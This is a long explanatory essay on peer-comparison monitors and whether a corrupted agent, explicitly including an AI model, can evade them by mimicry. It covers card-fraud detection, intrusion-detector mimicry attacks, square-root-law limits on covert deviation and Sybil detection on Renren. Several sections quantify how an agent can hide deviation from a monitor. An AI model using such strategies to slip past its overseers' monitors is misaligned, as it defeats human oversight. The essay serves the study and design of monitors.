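# Can a corrupted agent evade detection by imitating honest peers?

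## How peer comparison works and what mimicry must match

Peer comparison detects a misbehaving member of a group by checking each member against the others. Investigators have used it on bank cards, on employees who share a job description and on health-care claims sorted by region and speciality. They need many participants in the same role, most of them honest, and some measurement of what the participants do, but they don't need to describe the misbehaviour in advance.

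A peer-deviation monitor scores each agent by how far its behaviour differs from that of its peers. An agent may be an account, a program, a machine or an AI model. A corrupted agent pursues a hidden aim against the system it belongs to, while an honest peer has the same role and does what the system expects. A corrupted agent can try to evade the monitor through mimicry, which means keeping its hidden aim while making its monitored measurements resemble those of honest peers. Mimicry sometimes works, but it usually leaves the agent less room to pursue that aim. How much less can partly be calculated, and the calculation is the same for a fraudster, a hijacked program and a language model.

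### Building a monitor

For example, *Plastic Card Fraud Detection using Peer Group analysis* (Weston, Adams and colleagues, 2007) used four months of real transactions from about 4,000 accounts. None of the accounts had fraud in the first three months, and about 6% did in the fourth.

Their monitor first chooses peers for the target account. It divides the earlier records into eight windows and summarises each account's spending in every window. It then follows the 100 still-active accounts whose summaries were closest to the target's. The summaries use three features: the mean amount spent, the number of transactions, and how evenly the spending is spread over 17 kinds of merchant (cash machines count as one kind).

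Every midnight the monitor computes these three numbers over the past seven days, for the target and for its 100 peers. The peers supply the normal range for that week, in the form of a mean $\mu$ and a covariance matrix $C$, which records how much each feature varies and how the features vary together. If $y$ holds the target's three numbers, the target's score is its Mahalanobis distance from the peer mean:

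$$d=\sqrt{(y-\mu)^T C^{-1}(y-\mu)}$$

With a single feature, this is the number of standard deviations between the target and the mean of its peers. A holiday that raises everyone's spending also raises the mean, so the scores don't change. A monitor that compared each account only with its own past would raise many alarms that week.

Finally, the monitor flags every account whose distance exceeds a threshold. The data don't determine where to set it. A lower threshold catches more corrupted agents but also flags more honest ones that had an unusual week. The detection rate is the share of corrupted agents that the monitor flags, and the false-positive rate is the share of honest agents that it flags. Both rise as the threshold falls, so researchers often report a single number that covers all thresholds, the AUROC (the area under the curve that plots the detection rate against the false-positive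 rate). It equals the chance that the monitor scores a random corrupted agent above a random honest one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect separation.

A corrupted agent can exploit each of these steps. The card monitor skips accounts with no transactions that day, so long inactivity never counts as suspicious. Fraudulent accounts in the peer group do more damage. A few extreme peers widen the normal range until another fraudster fits inside it, which statisticians call masking, or shift the mean until an honest account looks odd, which they call swamping. Weston and colleagues countered this by keeping only the 75% of each peer group closest to their own peers.

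The choice of peers matters as much as the choice of features. Spending 2,000 pounds a week is unremarkable in a whole population but stands out among people who live on 200. The card monitor found frauds that were not outliers in the whole population. To evade it, a mimic has to resemble a particular hundred accounts, which is harder than resembling just any account. But the method requires such peers to exist, and the researchers warned that some accounts have none that track them closely.

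### Neighbours in a network

Accounts in social networks and marketplaces are already linked, so a monitor can compare each account with those it is linked to instead of searching for similar ones. This comparison relies on homophily, the tendency of linked nodes to be alike. *Birds of a Feather* (McPherson, Smith-Lovin and Cook, 2001) summarizes the principle as "Similarity breeds connection" and reviews the evidence for it in human networks, including marriage, friendship, work and advice.

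A graph neural network (GNN) classifies each node of a network by combining the node's features with those of its neighbours. *GraphTorque* (2025) sets out the general scheme, which works in rounds. The first round computes a message from each neighbour's features, adds up the messages, and merges the sum with the node's own features to produce a new description of the node. A second round does the same with the new descriptions, so it also brings in information from the neighbours' neighbours.

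The simplest version replaces each agent's score with the average of its own and its neighbours' scores. Suppose honest agents' scores scatter around 0 and corrupted agents' scores around 3, both with a standard deviation of 1, and each agent has ten neighbours. Averaging eleven scores cuts the standard deviation to about 0.3. A corrupted agent whose neighbours are also corrupted still averages 3, which is now ten standard deviations from the honest mean. If its ten neighbours are honest instead, its new score averages 3/11, or about 0.27, which is less than one standard deviation from the honest mean. At a threshold that allows 1% false positives, averaging cuts the chance of catching this agent from 75% to about 8%.

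Averaging over neighbours strengthens a signal they share and weakens one they don't. *Graph Neural Networks Applications Across Domains* (2026) names fraud as a field where the assumption of homophily (that connected nodes are alike) fails and where researchers had to rebuild the standard tools. A trained GNN can learn to give a node's own features more weight than plain averaging would, and some designs handle unlike neighbours separately.

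The usual measure, the homophily ratio, is the share of links that join two nodes of the same class, and it can hide the problem completely. Suppose a network has 1,000 agents with ten links each, or 5,000 links in all, and five of the agents are corrupted and link only to honest ones. The ratio is 4,950 out of 5,000, or 99%, which suggests that the network suits this method, even though none of the corrupted agents' neighbours are corrupted. *Unifying Graph Neural Networks Through a Common Layer Equation* (2026) makes the general point that one ratio for a whole graph can obscure the mixture at individual nodes.

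### Grades of imitation

The easiest kind of mimicry matches each measured feature separately. A fraudster, for example, looks up how many purchases a typical account makes and how large they are, and stays inside both ranges. This defeats a monitor that checks features one at a time, but it may not defeat one that uses the covariance matrix. Suppose two features each have a standard deviation of 1 and a correlation of 0.9 among honest peers, so that agents high on one are nearly always high on the other. An agent 1.5 above the mean on the first and 1.5 below it on the second looks normal on each feature alone, but its Mahalanobis distance is 6.7. A threshold of about 3 would let through 99% of honest agents. An agent 1.5 above the mean on both features has a distance of 1.5.

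Matching the joint distribution is much harder. The imitator has to reproduce how the features vary together and, if the monitor keeps records over time, how today's values depend on yesterday's. This requires good data on honest peers and enough control over its own behaviour to match many features at once. If it fully succeeds, no analysis of those measurements can distinguish it from honest peers, as the next part explains precisely.

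A corrupted agent can also copy everything one honest peer does. This takes no statistical skill, and each record looks authentic because it repeats what an honest agent actually did. But two honest agents with independent random variation hardly ever agree closely on 25 measurements in a row, so a monitor that looks for near-duplicates will find the pair at once, even though neither agent is far from the group. It won't be able to tell which of the two is the original. Copying also limits the agent's measured behaviour to what the peer did, so it can only do harm through something the monitor doesn't record.

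The term "mimicry attack" comes from computer security. Around 2000, one common kind of anomaly detector watched a program's system calls, the requests it makes to the operating system to open a file, read it or start another program. The detector stored every run of six consecutive calls made during normal operation in a database, and later raised an alarm if too many runs were missing from it. Wagner and Soto (2002), in *Mimicry Attacks on Host-Based Intrusion Detection Systems*, asked whether an intruder who had taken over a program could do damage using only sequences that the database allowed. They named this tactic, which Wagner and Dean had sketched a year earlier. They stated that a mimicry attack exists if and only if $A$, the set of call sequences that the detector accepts, overlaps with $M$, the set of sequences that achieve the intruder's goal.

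They tested this on a detector called pH. They trained it on two days of file downloads from a server program, confirmed that it caught an off-the-shelf attack script, and then had a computer search for a disguised version of the script. The first search found none, because three of the script's calls never appeared in any part of the database the intruder could reach, and padding could not fix that. They then replaced the original attack, which opened an interactive shell, with one that added a secret administrator account to the password file and needed only eight calls. In a few hours, the search found a way to pad those eight with more than a hundred calls that had no effect, so that the whole sequence matched the database at every step.

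The intruder gave up the shell, and with it the freedom to decide what to do next after getting in, but could still do about as much damage. Wagner and Soto acknowledged that their evidence was narrow. They tested one attack script, one server program and one detector, and checked the final sequence against the database without running it as a working exploit. Their result shows that the danger exists, but not how common it is. The disguise relied on the detector recording the name of each call and ignoring its arguments, so that opening a harmless library looked the same as opening the password file. Wagner and Soto therefore advised designers to record arguments and error codes and to use a smaller, more precise database, both of which would shrink $A$.

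They also assumed throughout that the intruder knew how the detector worked. Only an adaptive test, in which the attacker knows the defence and adjusts to it, is relevant to mimicry. A high detection rate against attackers who don't try to hide is very little evidence that the defence will catch those who do.

Their detector compared a program with its own recorded past, not with peers, but the overlap condition still applies, with $A$ now the set of behaviours within the threshold distance of the peer group. Live peers are harder to match than a stored database because they keep changing and an imitator has to keep up, whereas the database is fixed and an intruder can reconstruct most of it from similar machines.

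### A limit on every detector

Under the overlap condition, each behaviour is either acceptable or not. Most monitors instead use noisy scores, where honest and corrupted agents can both produce any score and differ only in how often they produce each one. Hypothesis testing gives the limit on how well a monitor can tell them apart in that case.

Let $P$ be the distribution of observations from honest agents and $Q$ the distribution from corrupted ones. However complicated a monitor is inside, it amounts to a set $F$ of observations that trigger a flag. Its false-positive rate is $P(F)$ and its detection rate is $Q(F)$. The total variation distance between $P$ and $Q$ is the largest value that $Q(F)-P(F)$ can take over all possible sets $F$; it also equals half the area between the two density curves. It follows directly that

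$$\text{detection rate} - \text{false-positive rate} \le TV(P,Q).$$

Chakraborty, Bedi and colleagues (2023), in *On the Possibilities of AI-Generated Text Detection*, used this bound to study when a detector can tell machine-written text from human writing. They point out that the best possible detector attains the bound by comparing how likely the observation is under each distribution. If an imitator matches the joint distribution perfectly, the distance is zero and the monitor flags corrupted agents exactly as often as honest ones. No algorithm can do better unless the monitor measures something new.

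Imitation is usually imperfect. Suppose honest scores follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and a corrupted agent's scores have the same standard deviation but a different mean. If the operators allow 1% false positives, the threshold is 2.33.

| Shift in the mean | Observations averaged | Detection rate | AUROC | Total variation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1 | 75% | 0.98 | 0.87 |
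| 1 | 1 | 9% | 0.76 | 0.38 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 3% | 0.64 | 0.20 |
| 0.5 | 25 | 57% | 0.96 | 0.79 |
| 0.5 | 100 | over 99% | over 0.99 | 0.99 |

An agent that cuts its deviation from 3 to 1 keeps a third of it and lowers its risk of detection from 75% to 9%. This trade favors the agent, so detection rates for crude attacks are a poor guide to detection rates for careful ones. The AUROC column makes the monitor look more effective in the middle rows than it is. At an AUROC of 0.76, the monitor still misses about 91% of these agents when the false positive rate is 1%.

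The total variation limit can also be far above what a monitor achieves. For a shift of 0.5, the limit is a detection rate of 21% at 1% false positives, but the monitor detects only 3% of corrupted agents. The monitor reaches the limit only if its operators lower the threshold to 0.25, where it flags 60% of corrupted agents and 40% of honest ones.

The last two rows show the same small shift, observed for longer. Averaging 25 independent observations divides the random scatter by 5 and leaves the shift unchanged, so a gap of half a standard deviation becomes a gap of 2.5 standard deviations of the average. Chakraborty and colleagues are optimistic about text detection because of this effect. The number of samples a detector needs grows roughly as one over the square of the total variation distance. If the distance halves, the monitor needs about four times as many observations, but with enough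 observations it can detect any fixed distance above zero.

### Small deviations over many rounds

If a longer record helps the monitor detect deviations, the imitator has to make them smaller as the record grows. The question is how much it can still deviate in total without being detected.

Let the agent shift its score by $\delta$ in each of $n$ rounds. The sum of $n$ honest scores has mean 0 and standard deviation $\sqrt{n}$. The corrupted agent's sum has the same standard deviation but a mean of $n\delta$, which is $n\delta/\sqrt{n}=\delta\sqrt{n}$ standard deviations from the honest mean. Suppose the agent accepts a 9% risk of being flagged at the end. The table gives an allowable gap of 1 standard deviation, so $\delta=1/\sqrt{n}$ and the total deviation is $n\delta=\sqrt{n}$. Over 100 rounds, the agent can shift its score by 0.1 per round, for a total of 10. Over 10,000 rounds, it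 can shift its score by 0.01 per round, for a total of 100. As the number of rounds grows, the agent can hide more total deviation, but the shift per round approaches zero.

One might suspect that this depends on the monitor using a plain sum, or on normal scores. It doesn't. The general argument uses relative entropy, $D$, which is the average logarithm of how much likelier an honest observation is under the honest distribution than under the corrupted one. Total variation is at most $\sqrt{D/2}$ (Pinsker's inequality). Over independent rounds $D$ simply adds up, so $n$ rounds give $n$ times the value for one. And for small shifts $D$ is proportional to the square of the shift, because it has its minimum, zero, where the two distributions coincide; for the normal scores above it is exactly $\delta^2/2$. Putting these together,

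$$TV \le \sqrt{\frac{n\,\delta^2}{4}} = \frac{\delta\sqrt{n}}{2}.$$

An agent that keeps $\delta\sqrt{n}$ small is safe from every possible test on those measurements. One that lets it grow loses to simple averaging.

Bash, Goeckel and Towsley (2012), in *Limits of Reliable Communication with Low Probability of Detection on AWGN Channels*, proved the corresponding result for radio, now known as the square-root law of covert communication. In their model, Alice transmits to Bob while a warden, Willie, tries to decide whether he is receiving her signal or only noise. If Alice and Bob share a secret code and Willie's receiver has a known minimum of noise, Alice can send on the order of $\sqrt{n}$ bits in $n$ uses of the channel while keeping Willie as close to guessing as she likes. If she tries to send more, then as $n$ grows either Willie detects her almost surely or Bob cannot decode the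 message. To detect her, Willie only needs to measure the total power he receives. Steganography, the hiding of messages in pictures or text, follows a similar law, under which a sender can safely alter about $\sqrt{n}$ of $n$ symbols.

In the radio case, Alice's total signal power can grow as $\sqrt{n}$. Her signal has no fixed sign, so it looks to Willie like slightly larger noise. An agent that pushes in unpredictable directions can similarly make a bigger push in each round than one that always pushes the same way, because the size of its push shrinks as $1/n^{1/4}$ instead of $1/\sqrt{n}$. But random pushes tend to cancel, so an agent that wants to move something a long way has to push consistently in one direction.

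*Square-Root Law for Covert Communication with Warden-Favorable Side Information* (Ahmadi, Deppe and colleagues, 2026) brings the theorem closer to peer comparison. The warden first subtracts every public signal he can predict and then tests what remains, much as a monitor subtracts the peer average. The square-root law still holds. Alice hides the largest total by using equal power in every round if the noise is steady, and by concentrating on the noisiest rounds if it varies, with power proportional to the square of the noise variance. A mimic using the same strategy would do most of its harm on the tasks where honest peers disagree most.

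The law depends on two assumptions, and real monitors often violate both. The first is that rounds are independent. Positively correlated scores carry less information about the average than the same number of independent ones. If each honest score has a correlation of 0.5 with the one before, and the correlation halves with every further step, averaging 25 observations catches the shift of 0.5 only about 20% of the time, compared with 57% when rounds are independent.

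The other assumption is that the monitor compares agents against the right honest distribution, and its failure does more harm. Honest agents differ from one another in lasting ways. For example, one shopper may always spend a little more than others, and one reviewer may always be a little harsher. Suppose these personal offsets have a standard deviation of 0.5, the same size as the corrupted agent's shift. Averaging removes the noise within each agent's record but not the offsets. With 100 observations, the detection rate is about 9%, compared with over 99% in the table, and further observations barely raise it. The corrupted agent can then shift by 0.5 in every round for as long as it likes, and its total shift grows in proportion to $n$. Ahmadi and colleagues exclude lasting uncertainty about the noise from their theorem for this reason, and note that it can lead to linear growth.

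An attacker can also reset the count by running many fake accounts, because the law applies to one continuous record and each account starts a new one unless the monitor can link them. Small biases repeated over training rounds raise the same issue in distributed machine learning, where operators have to decide how much of each worker's history to keep.

### Few corrupted agents, many false alarms

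Corrupted agents are usually rare, so most flags can be wrong even when the false-positive rate is only 1%. If 5 of 1,000 agents are corrupted, the monitor wrongly flags about 10 of the 995 honest ones. When the corrupted agents are careless and have a shift of 3, it also catches about 4 of the 5, so 27% of its flags are right. When they have a shift of 1, it catches about one for every two runs of the test, and about 4% of its flags are right. Even if the monitor caught all five, about two-thirds of its flags would be wrong.

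Axelsson's *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (2000) showed how extreme this gets when the events are rarer still. He imagined a small office network that logs a million records a day, 20 of which come from two intrusions. A detector that catches every intrusion and has a false-alarm rate of one in 100,000 is right in 66% of its alarms. At one in 1,000, it is right in about 2%. Drawing on studies of operators in power stations and mills, he argued that people stop believing an alarm well before that point. He thought most would have stopped by the time half the alarms were false.

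Repeated testing produces more false flags. An honest agent that faces a fresh test every day, with a 1% chance of a false flag each time, has a 63% chance of at least one flag within 100 days. Operators can reduce this problem by pooling a long record into one test. With 100 independent observations and a stricter false-positive rate of 0.1%, the monitor still catches 97% of agents with a shift of 0.5.

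A stricter threshold reduces false positives but lets a careful mimic deviate further. At a 1% false-positive rate, an agent that accepts a 9% risk of detection can deviate from the peer average by 1 standard deviation. At 0.1%, the same risk lets it deviate by 1.76 standard deviations, so it can hide about three-quarters more deviation over any number of rounds.

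## Fake accounts on Renren

An attacker who runs many fake accounts, called Sybils, can spread its activity so thinly that no single record reveals it. John Douceur described the Sybil attack in 2002 as a threat to systems that rely on voting, and it also works against systems that count ratings, shares or friends. *SoK* (Alvisi, Clement and colleagues, 2013) reviews the defences and explains why simple ones work poorly. Getting past a CAPTCHA (a puzzle meant to keep out programs) costs an attacker a fraction of a cent, and blocking an internet address also blocks everyone else who shares it.

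Sybils also undermine peer comparison directly, because when there are enough of them, they are compared with each other. Defenders therefore looked for something an attacker can't create alone, and in 2006 Haifeng Yu and colleagues chose friendship with real people. An attacker can link its Sybils to each other as densely as it likes, but a link between a Sybil and an honest user, called an attack edge, needs that user's consent. Yu's two systems, SybilGuard and SybilLimit, assume that few people will consent.

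### How random walks use scarce links

A random walk starts at one account, moves to a randomly chosen friend, then to a random friend of that friend, and so on. In a well-connected network of $n$ users, after about $\log n$ steps, the walk's last link is equally likely to be any link in the network, wherever the walk started.

SybilLimit tests an account by comparing those last links. In Alvisi and colleagues' simplified version, the honest part of the network has $m$ links. A trusted user and the account being tested each run about $\sqrt{m}$ walks and list the last link of each. The user accepts the account if the two lists share a link. Two random lists of that length overlap with probability $1-1/e$, or 63%, and doubling the length of both raises this to 98%. If the account belonged to a separate network, the lists would never overlap.

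A random walk can cross between honest users and Sybils only over the links that join them, called attack edges. Suppose honest users have a million links among themselves and there are 1,000 attack edges. A ten-step walk from an honest user then reaches a Sybil about 0.5% of the time. With 100,000 attack edges, it does so about 39% of the time, and the test is of little use.

SybilLimit accepts on the order of $\log n$ Sybils per attack edge, compared with $\sqrt{n}\log n$ for SybilGuard (Heeb, Plesner and Wattenhofer, 2024, *Sybil Detection using Graph Neural Networks*). For a million users, ignoring constant factors, that is about 14 Sybils per attack edge instead of 14,000. An attacker gains nothing by creating accounts beyond this limit and has to fool more people instead. SybilLimit's guarantee holds only if the number of attack edges stays well below $n/\log n$, which is about 72,000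 for a million users.

Scarce links matter because an attacker can freely copy almost everything else about a network's structure. Alvisi and colleagues took a Facebook network of 63,392 users and 816,886 friendships, attached an exact copy as the Sybil region, and asked how many attack edges, or links between the two, would make the result look normal. The attacker needed none to match the distribution of friend counts, but conductance was much harder to match. A group's conductance is the number of links that leave it divided by its members' total number of links, and a network's conductance is that of its most isolated large group. The honest network's conductance was about 0.020. The combined network's was 0.005 with 8,119 attack edges, which exposes the bottleneck between the two halves, and 0.020 with 81,434, or one for every ten honest friendships.

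Sybil defenses based on social networks can also mistake honest users for fake accounts. In *An Analysis of Social Network-Based Sybil Defenses*, Viswanath, Post and colleagues (2010) compared SybilGuard, SybilLimit and two related schemes. They found that all four rank accounts by how well they connect to a trusted user, then cut the ranking off at some point. On an artificial network of two communities with 256 members each, the rankings disagreed about the order within each community but agreed almost perfectly in placing the trusted user's own community first. All four schemes therefore work by detecting the community around a trusted user. This makes an honest user in a distant community hard to distinguish from a Sybil, and it lets a Sybil pass as honest by carefully placing a few links inside the trusted user's community.

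### The Sybils on Renren

All of this work added artificial Sybils to real social networks. *Uncovering Social Network Sybils in the Wild* (Yang, Wilson and colleagues, 2011) reported how real Sybils behaved on Renren, then China's largest social network, with 120 million users and features much like Facebook's. The company gave the researchers its internal records, including rejected friend requests and when each link formed. Yang, Wilson and colleagues (2014) extended the study under the same title, adding click records and simulated attacks.

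The data covered 667,723 Sybils that Renren had banned. More than 70% of them (80% in the paper's detailed analysis) had no link to any other Sybil. The rest formed 7,094 separate groups, nearly all with fewer than ten members, plus one giant group of 63,541. The giant group had 134,941 links between Sybils and 9,848,881 attack edges, so its members averaged about 155 honest friends and four fake ones, whereas SybilLimit was built to find dense clusters of Sybils. Ignoring constant factors, the giant group alone had more attack edges than SybilLimit's guarantee could tolerate on a network of Renren's size.

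The links between Sybils were mostly accidental. An attacker who wanted its accounts to make each other look established would link them before they approached strangers. Yang and colleagues sorted the friendships of 1,000 Sybils from the giant group by date and found the links to other Sybils scattered almost at random. They concluded that the likely cause was the spammers' software, one package of which sold for $37. It sent requests to popular users, who accept strangers more readily. Successful Sybils become popular themselves, so another attacker's software, or even the same attacker's, sometimes sends them requests, and Sybils accept nearly every request they get.

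Structural mimicry defeated the assumption behind SybilLimit, apparently unintentionally. On Renren only friends could post on a user's wall, so spammers had to befriend honest users before they could post spam there. Those friendships also hid the Sybils from structural detectors, so the disguise took no extra effort.

Alvisi and colleagues simulated the same pattern on their Facebook network, with isolated Sybils that each had many honest friends, and ran five structural detectors on it. Their AUROC ranged from 0.34 to 0.49, worse than guessing, so the detectors rated Sybils as slightly more trustworthy than honest users.

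### Why Renren caught them anyway

The Sybils matched honest users in whom they were linked to, but not in how those links formed. Yang and colleagues compared 1,000 known Sybils with 1,000 normal accounts, all of which volunteers had checked by hand, and found large differences in their friend requests.

Strangers accepted only 26% of the fake accounts' friend requests, while normal users had 79% of theirs accepted, mostly by people they already knew. The fake accounts also sent far more requests. A limit of 40 requests an hour would have caught about 70% of them without flagging any of the normal accounts.

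A Sybil's friends were rarely friends with each other. The clustering coefficient is the share of all pairs of a user's friends who are also friends with each other. Over each account's first 50 friends, it averaged 0.0386 for normal users and 0.0006 for Sybils. Fifty friends make 1,225 pairs, so a normal user had about 47 connected pairs on average, while a Sybil typically had one or none.

A standard machine-learning classifier trained on these features correctly identified 99% of the Sybils and 99% of the normal accounts. A simple rule did about as well, catching 98.7% of the Sybils and wrongly flagging 0.5% of the normal accounts. It flagged an account if strangers accepted fewer than half of its requests, it sent more than 20 requests in the period measured, and its clustering coefficient was below 0.01. Renren deployed a detector based on the same three measurements in August 2010 and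 had used it to ban about 100,000 accounts by February 2011.

Because most accounts on the network are honest, even a 0.5% false positive rate would produce many wrongful flags. Among 120 million users, it would produce about 600,000, six times the number of bans that actually resulted from the detector. The live version must have been stricter, or ordinary users less active than those in the sample. Renren continually adjusted its thresholds in response to complaints from banned users, and kept the values secret.

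During two weeks in December 2010, complaints came to about 1.5% of bans, and nearly half of the complainants turned out to be Sybils. Some wrongly banned users presumably left without complaining, so the complaint rate may not be the upper limit on mistaken bans that Yang and colleagues take it to be. Still, mistakes on a large scale would have been hard to miss.

### Features that other people set

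An attacker controls how many requests a fake account sends, which photo it shows and what it clicks on. Most Sybils on Renren already had complete profiles with attractive photos, and 77% presented themselves as women, compared with 47% of all users. Their clicks were less convincing, since normal users spent 58% of their clicks on photos, while Sybils spent about 3% on photos and most on finding friends. But a program can click on photos too, and an attacker who learns that a monitor records these things can change them with a little programming and some time.

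The acceptance rate and the clustering coefficient depend on what other people do. A fake account can't accept its own friend requests or make two strangers befriend each other. Yang and colleagues made this point when they considered how attackers might adapt, and named these two features as the most important for that reason.

However, the published rule flagged only accounts that met all three conditions. This protected honest users, but a Sybil could escape by avoiding just one condition, for example by sending requests slowly. An attacker could then make up the lost volume by running more accounts. A rule that scored acceptance and clustering without requiring high volume would prevent this, but it would also flag more honest newcomers who don't know many people yet.

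If the attacker can't slow down, it has to raise its acceptance rate, and the price of doing so can be calculated. Suppose honest strangers accept a fraction $\alpha$ of a Sybil's requests, and the Sybil sends a fraction $p$ of its requests to other Sybils, which always accept. Its overall acceptance rate is

$$p+\alpha(1-p).$$

With $\alpha=0.26$, every 100 requests produce the following links:

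| Acceptance rate the Sybil aims for | Links to other Sybils | Links to honest users |
|---|---|---|
| 26%, with no mimicry | 0 | 26 |
| 50%, the published threshold | 32 | 18 |
| 79%, the average for normal users | 72 | 7 |

To match an average user's acceptance rate, the Sybil gives up almost three-quarters of its reach and ends up with ten fake friends for every honest one. This is the dense cluster that structural detectors were built to find. The Sybils on Renren could evade those detectors without giving anything up as long as nobody checked acceptance rates, but once somebody did, evading either check exposed them to the other.

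Yang and colleagues simulated this attack on the part of Renren that served Peking University, which had 170,000 users. They added 1,000 Sybils that kept their acceptance rates at 50% by befriending each other, then ran an ordinary community-detection program, which put all the Sybils into one community every time. When each Sybil had sent 100 requests, 99% of that community were Sybils. By 2,000 requests, that share had fallen to about 64% because so many honest friends had joined the community. An attacker could therefore build up links first and start spamming only when a ban on the whole community would hit hundreds of real people.

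Their remedy was to measure acceptance for the community as a whole, counting only requests sent to people outside it. Links between Sybils can't raise this figure, and in the simulations it separated fake communities from real ones however many requests the Sybils sent. However, the simulated Sybils picked their honest targets at random, which a clever attacker wouldn't do.

### Befriending people who accept anyone

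Some people accept every friend request. An attacker can find them by sacrificing a few fake accounts, which send requests to everybody and record who accepts before the platform bans the accounts. The remaining fake accounts then send requests only to those people. *Friend or Faux* (Breuer, Eilat and Weinsberg, 2020) describes this as a sampling attack. It raises the acceptance rate without any links between fake accounts, so the trade-off in the table no longer applies.

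Data from Facebook suggest that fake accounts there were already getting past a simple check of how often their friend requests were accepted. Breuer and colleagues, two of whom worked at Facebook, found that many new fake accounts had few or no rejections. Ranking new accounts by their share of rejected requests generally gave an AUROC below 0.7.

The SybilEdge algorithm recovered much of the lost signal by taking into account who had accepted each request. It estimates from past requests how often each user accepts real accounts and how often fake ones. Suppose a careful user accepts 80% of requests from real people and 10% of those from fakes. Her acceptance divides the odds that the sender is fake by 8, and her refusal multiplies them by 4.5. A user who accepts both kinds equally often leaves the odds unchanged. A sampling attack therefore neither lowers nor raises the algorithm's estimate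 that the Sybil is fake.

SybilEdge also uses an account's choice of targets, since fakes and real people tend to approach different users. Breuer and colleagues trained it on three months of requests and tested it on accounts that joined in the following week. Among new accounts with more than 15 requests, it reached an AUROC of 0.80 using responses alone and 0.91 using both responses and choice of targets. On a smaller network from one country, the best of the older structural methods peaked at 0.77 and fell to chance level for the most active accounts, because those fakes had befriended so many users who accept requests indiscriminately.

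The increase from 0.80 to 0.91 comes from using target choice, which the attacker controls. A Sybil can copy real users' choice of targets, so SybilEdge has a setting that ignores it. With that setting, SybilEdge detects current fakes less well but is more resistant to future fakes that copy real users' choices. Even the 0.80 may be too high, because the labels came from Facebook's other classifiers, and any fake that had evaded those counted as a real user.

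Sampling confines the Sybil to people who accept anyone. This hinders a spammer far less than it would hinder an attacker who needed the trust of somebody careful, because people who accept anyone may well be the ones a spammer most wants to reach.

### The Sybils that nobody caught

Renren's data have a similar labeling problem. All 667,723 Sybils in the data were accounts that Renren had caught, so a successful mimic would be missing from the data or counted among the normal users.

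This matters most for the 100,000 accounts that the new detector found. It looked for low clustering and low acceptance, so it would have missed Sybils that befriended each other in tight groups, and the scarcity of such groups among the accounts it found is weak evidence that they are rare. The other 560,000 accounts are better evidence, because Renren found them through shared internet addresses, spam keywords, unusual activity and user complaints, none of which depends on whether Sybils befriend each other. Yang and colleagues argue that several years of data from such different methods probably include the great majority of Sybils. They also cite a Twitter study in which 88% of fake accounts were dormant for a week or less. That suggests few Sybils were missed because they hadn't started spamming yet, but it doesn't rule out Sybils careful enough never to trip a filter.

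This weakens the 99% accuracy figure more than the finding about clustering. Hundreds of thousands of Sybils didn't cluster, which is enough to refute the assumption that Sybils do, whatever the uncaught ones were doing. The 99% accuracy applies to Sybils that resemble those Renren already knew how to catch. The people running them had no idea what the new detector measured, so this was not an adaptive test.

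Some Sybils do cluster. Tuenti, another social network, successfully used a detector called SybilRank, which starts short random walks from several trusted users and ranks accounts by how often the walks reach them, adjusted for their number of friends. It found large groups of Sybils in regular shapes such as stars and trees, with few links to honest users. Tuenti's attackers may have been less ambitious than Renren's. The difference may also come from the detector, because SybilRank can only find Sybils that have few links to honest users and so would have found clusters on either network if any existed. Alvisi and colleagues note that some of Tuenti's remaining accounts were also Sybils, and that the company kept their number and nature confidential. The Renren sample depends less on any single detector, so it is the better guide to how Sybils link.

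Wang, Mohanlal and colleagues point out in *Social Turing Tests* that Renren's method wouldn't work on Twitter, where a spammer can message anyone by mentioning their name and so needs no friends. The method relies on other people's responses, which are informative only when the attacker needs them.

Even so, accounts that work together toward a hidden aim can leave a trace. Of the 237,205 Sybils on Renren that had shared links before their bans, more than half had shared exactly the same set of links as at least one other Sybil, and such pairs usually posted on the same days. Yang and colleagues could group Sybils by shared content although they had no friendships with each other. Groups of accounts that sell followers leave dense blocks of follower links for much the same reason. Varying the content would hide the connection, but a spammer who wants to push one page onto Renren's list of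 popular posts needs many accounts to share that page.

### Trusting a few accounts instead of judging all of them

SybilLimit was designed to let every honest user judge every other account. Alvisi and colleagues concluded that this goal was unrealistic in networks made up of many loosely connected communities, and proposed giving each user a whitelist of trustworthy nearby accounts instead.

Their method also uses random walks, but at each step the walk has a small chance of jumping back to the trusted user where it began, so it stays mostly near that user. An account's trust score is how often the walk visits it divided by its number of friends, which stops a Sybil from gaining trust by having many friends. They proved that if a community is well connected inside and has few enough links to the outside, then for almost any starting member, the top of the ranking consists almost entirely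 of that community. On the Facebook network, the method tolerated five times as many attack edges as SybilLimit at about the same accuracy.

A Sybil can evade a monitor that flags suspicious accounts just by not standing out, but to get onto a whitelist it has to gain links inside a particular community. Renren's Sybils were good at gaining links, and in the simulation of their attack the whitelist method scored 0.37, worse than SybilLimit. Alvisi and colleagues therefore recommended using it after simpler checks, such as the acceptance rate, which force Sybils back into clusters where random walks can find them.

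*More Efficient Sybil Detection Mechanisms Leveraging Resistance of Users to Attack Requests* (Safarpoor Dehkordi and Zehmakan, 2025) builds trust from people's responses more directly. It calls a user resistant if they reject all requests from Sybils. If Alice is honest and resistant, the accounts she has agreed to link to must be honest. If one of those accounts, Bob, is also resistant, the accounts he has agreed to link to must be honest too, and so on. A platform can find out who is resistant by sending friend requests from its own fake accounts, but it can test only a limited number of users this way because the requests are a form of spam.

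They tested the idea against a simulated attacker that copies the links among a group of real users, so that each Sybil has an honest double. The attacker also gives each Sybil as many outside friends as its double has, and in one version sends friend requests to the double's own friends. When about a quarter of users were willing to accept Sybils, the extra honest accounts found through the chains improved three existing detectors. Downgrading links to users who accept Sybils helped less consistently, because only about 20% of the suspicious links were real attack edges.

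Real people aren't so consistent. If each supposedly resistant user has a 5% chance of having let in a Sybil at their link in the chain, a chain of five is sound only 77% of the time. The Sybils and the users' resistance were both simulated, so it is still unknown how far such chains would reach on a live network. An attacker could also program its Sybils to reject suspicious requests so that they look resistant when the platform tests them.

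### Accounts run by language models

Language models make it much easier to imitate the features that an account's owner sets. When Wang and colleagues showed people real and fake profiles collected from Renren and Facebook around 2012, experts and students identified the fakes very reliably, and very few fakes fooled every group of judges. Many of the fakes used photos copied from elsewhere on the web. An attacker can now generate an original face, a consistent life story and years of plausible posts.

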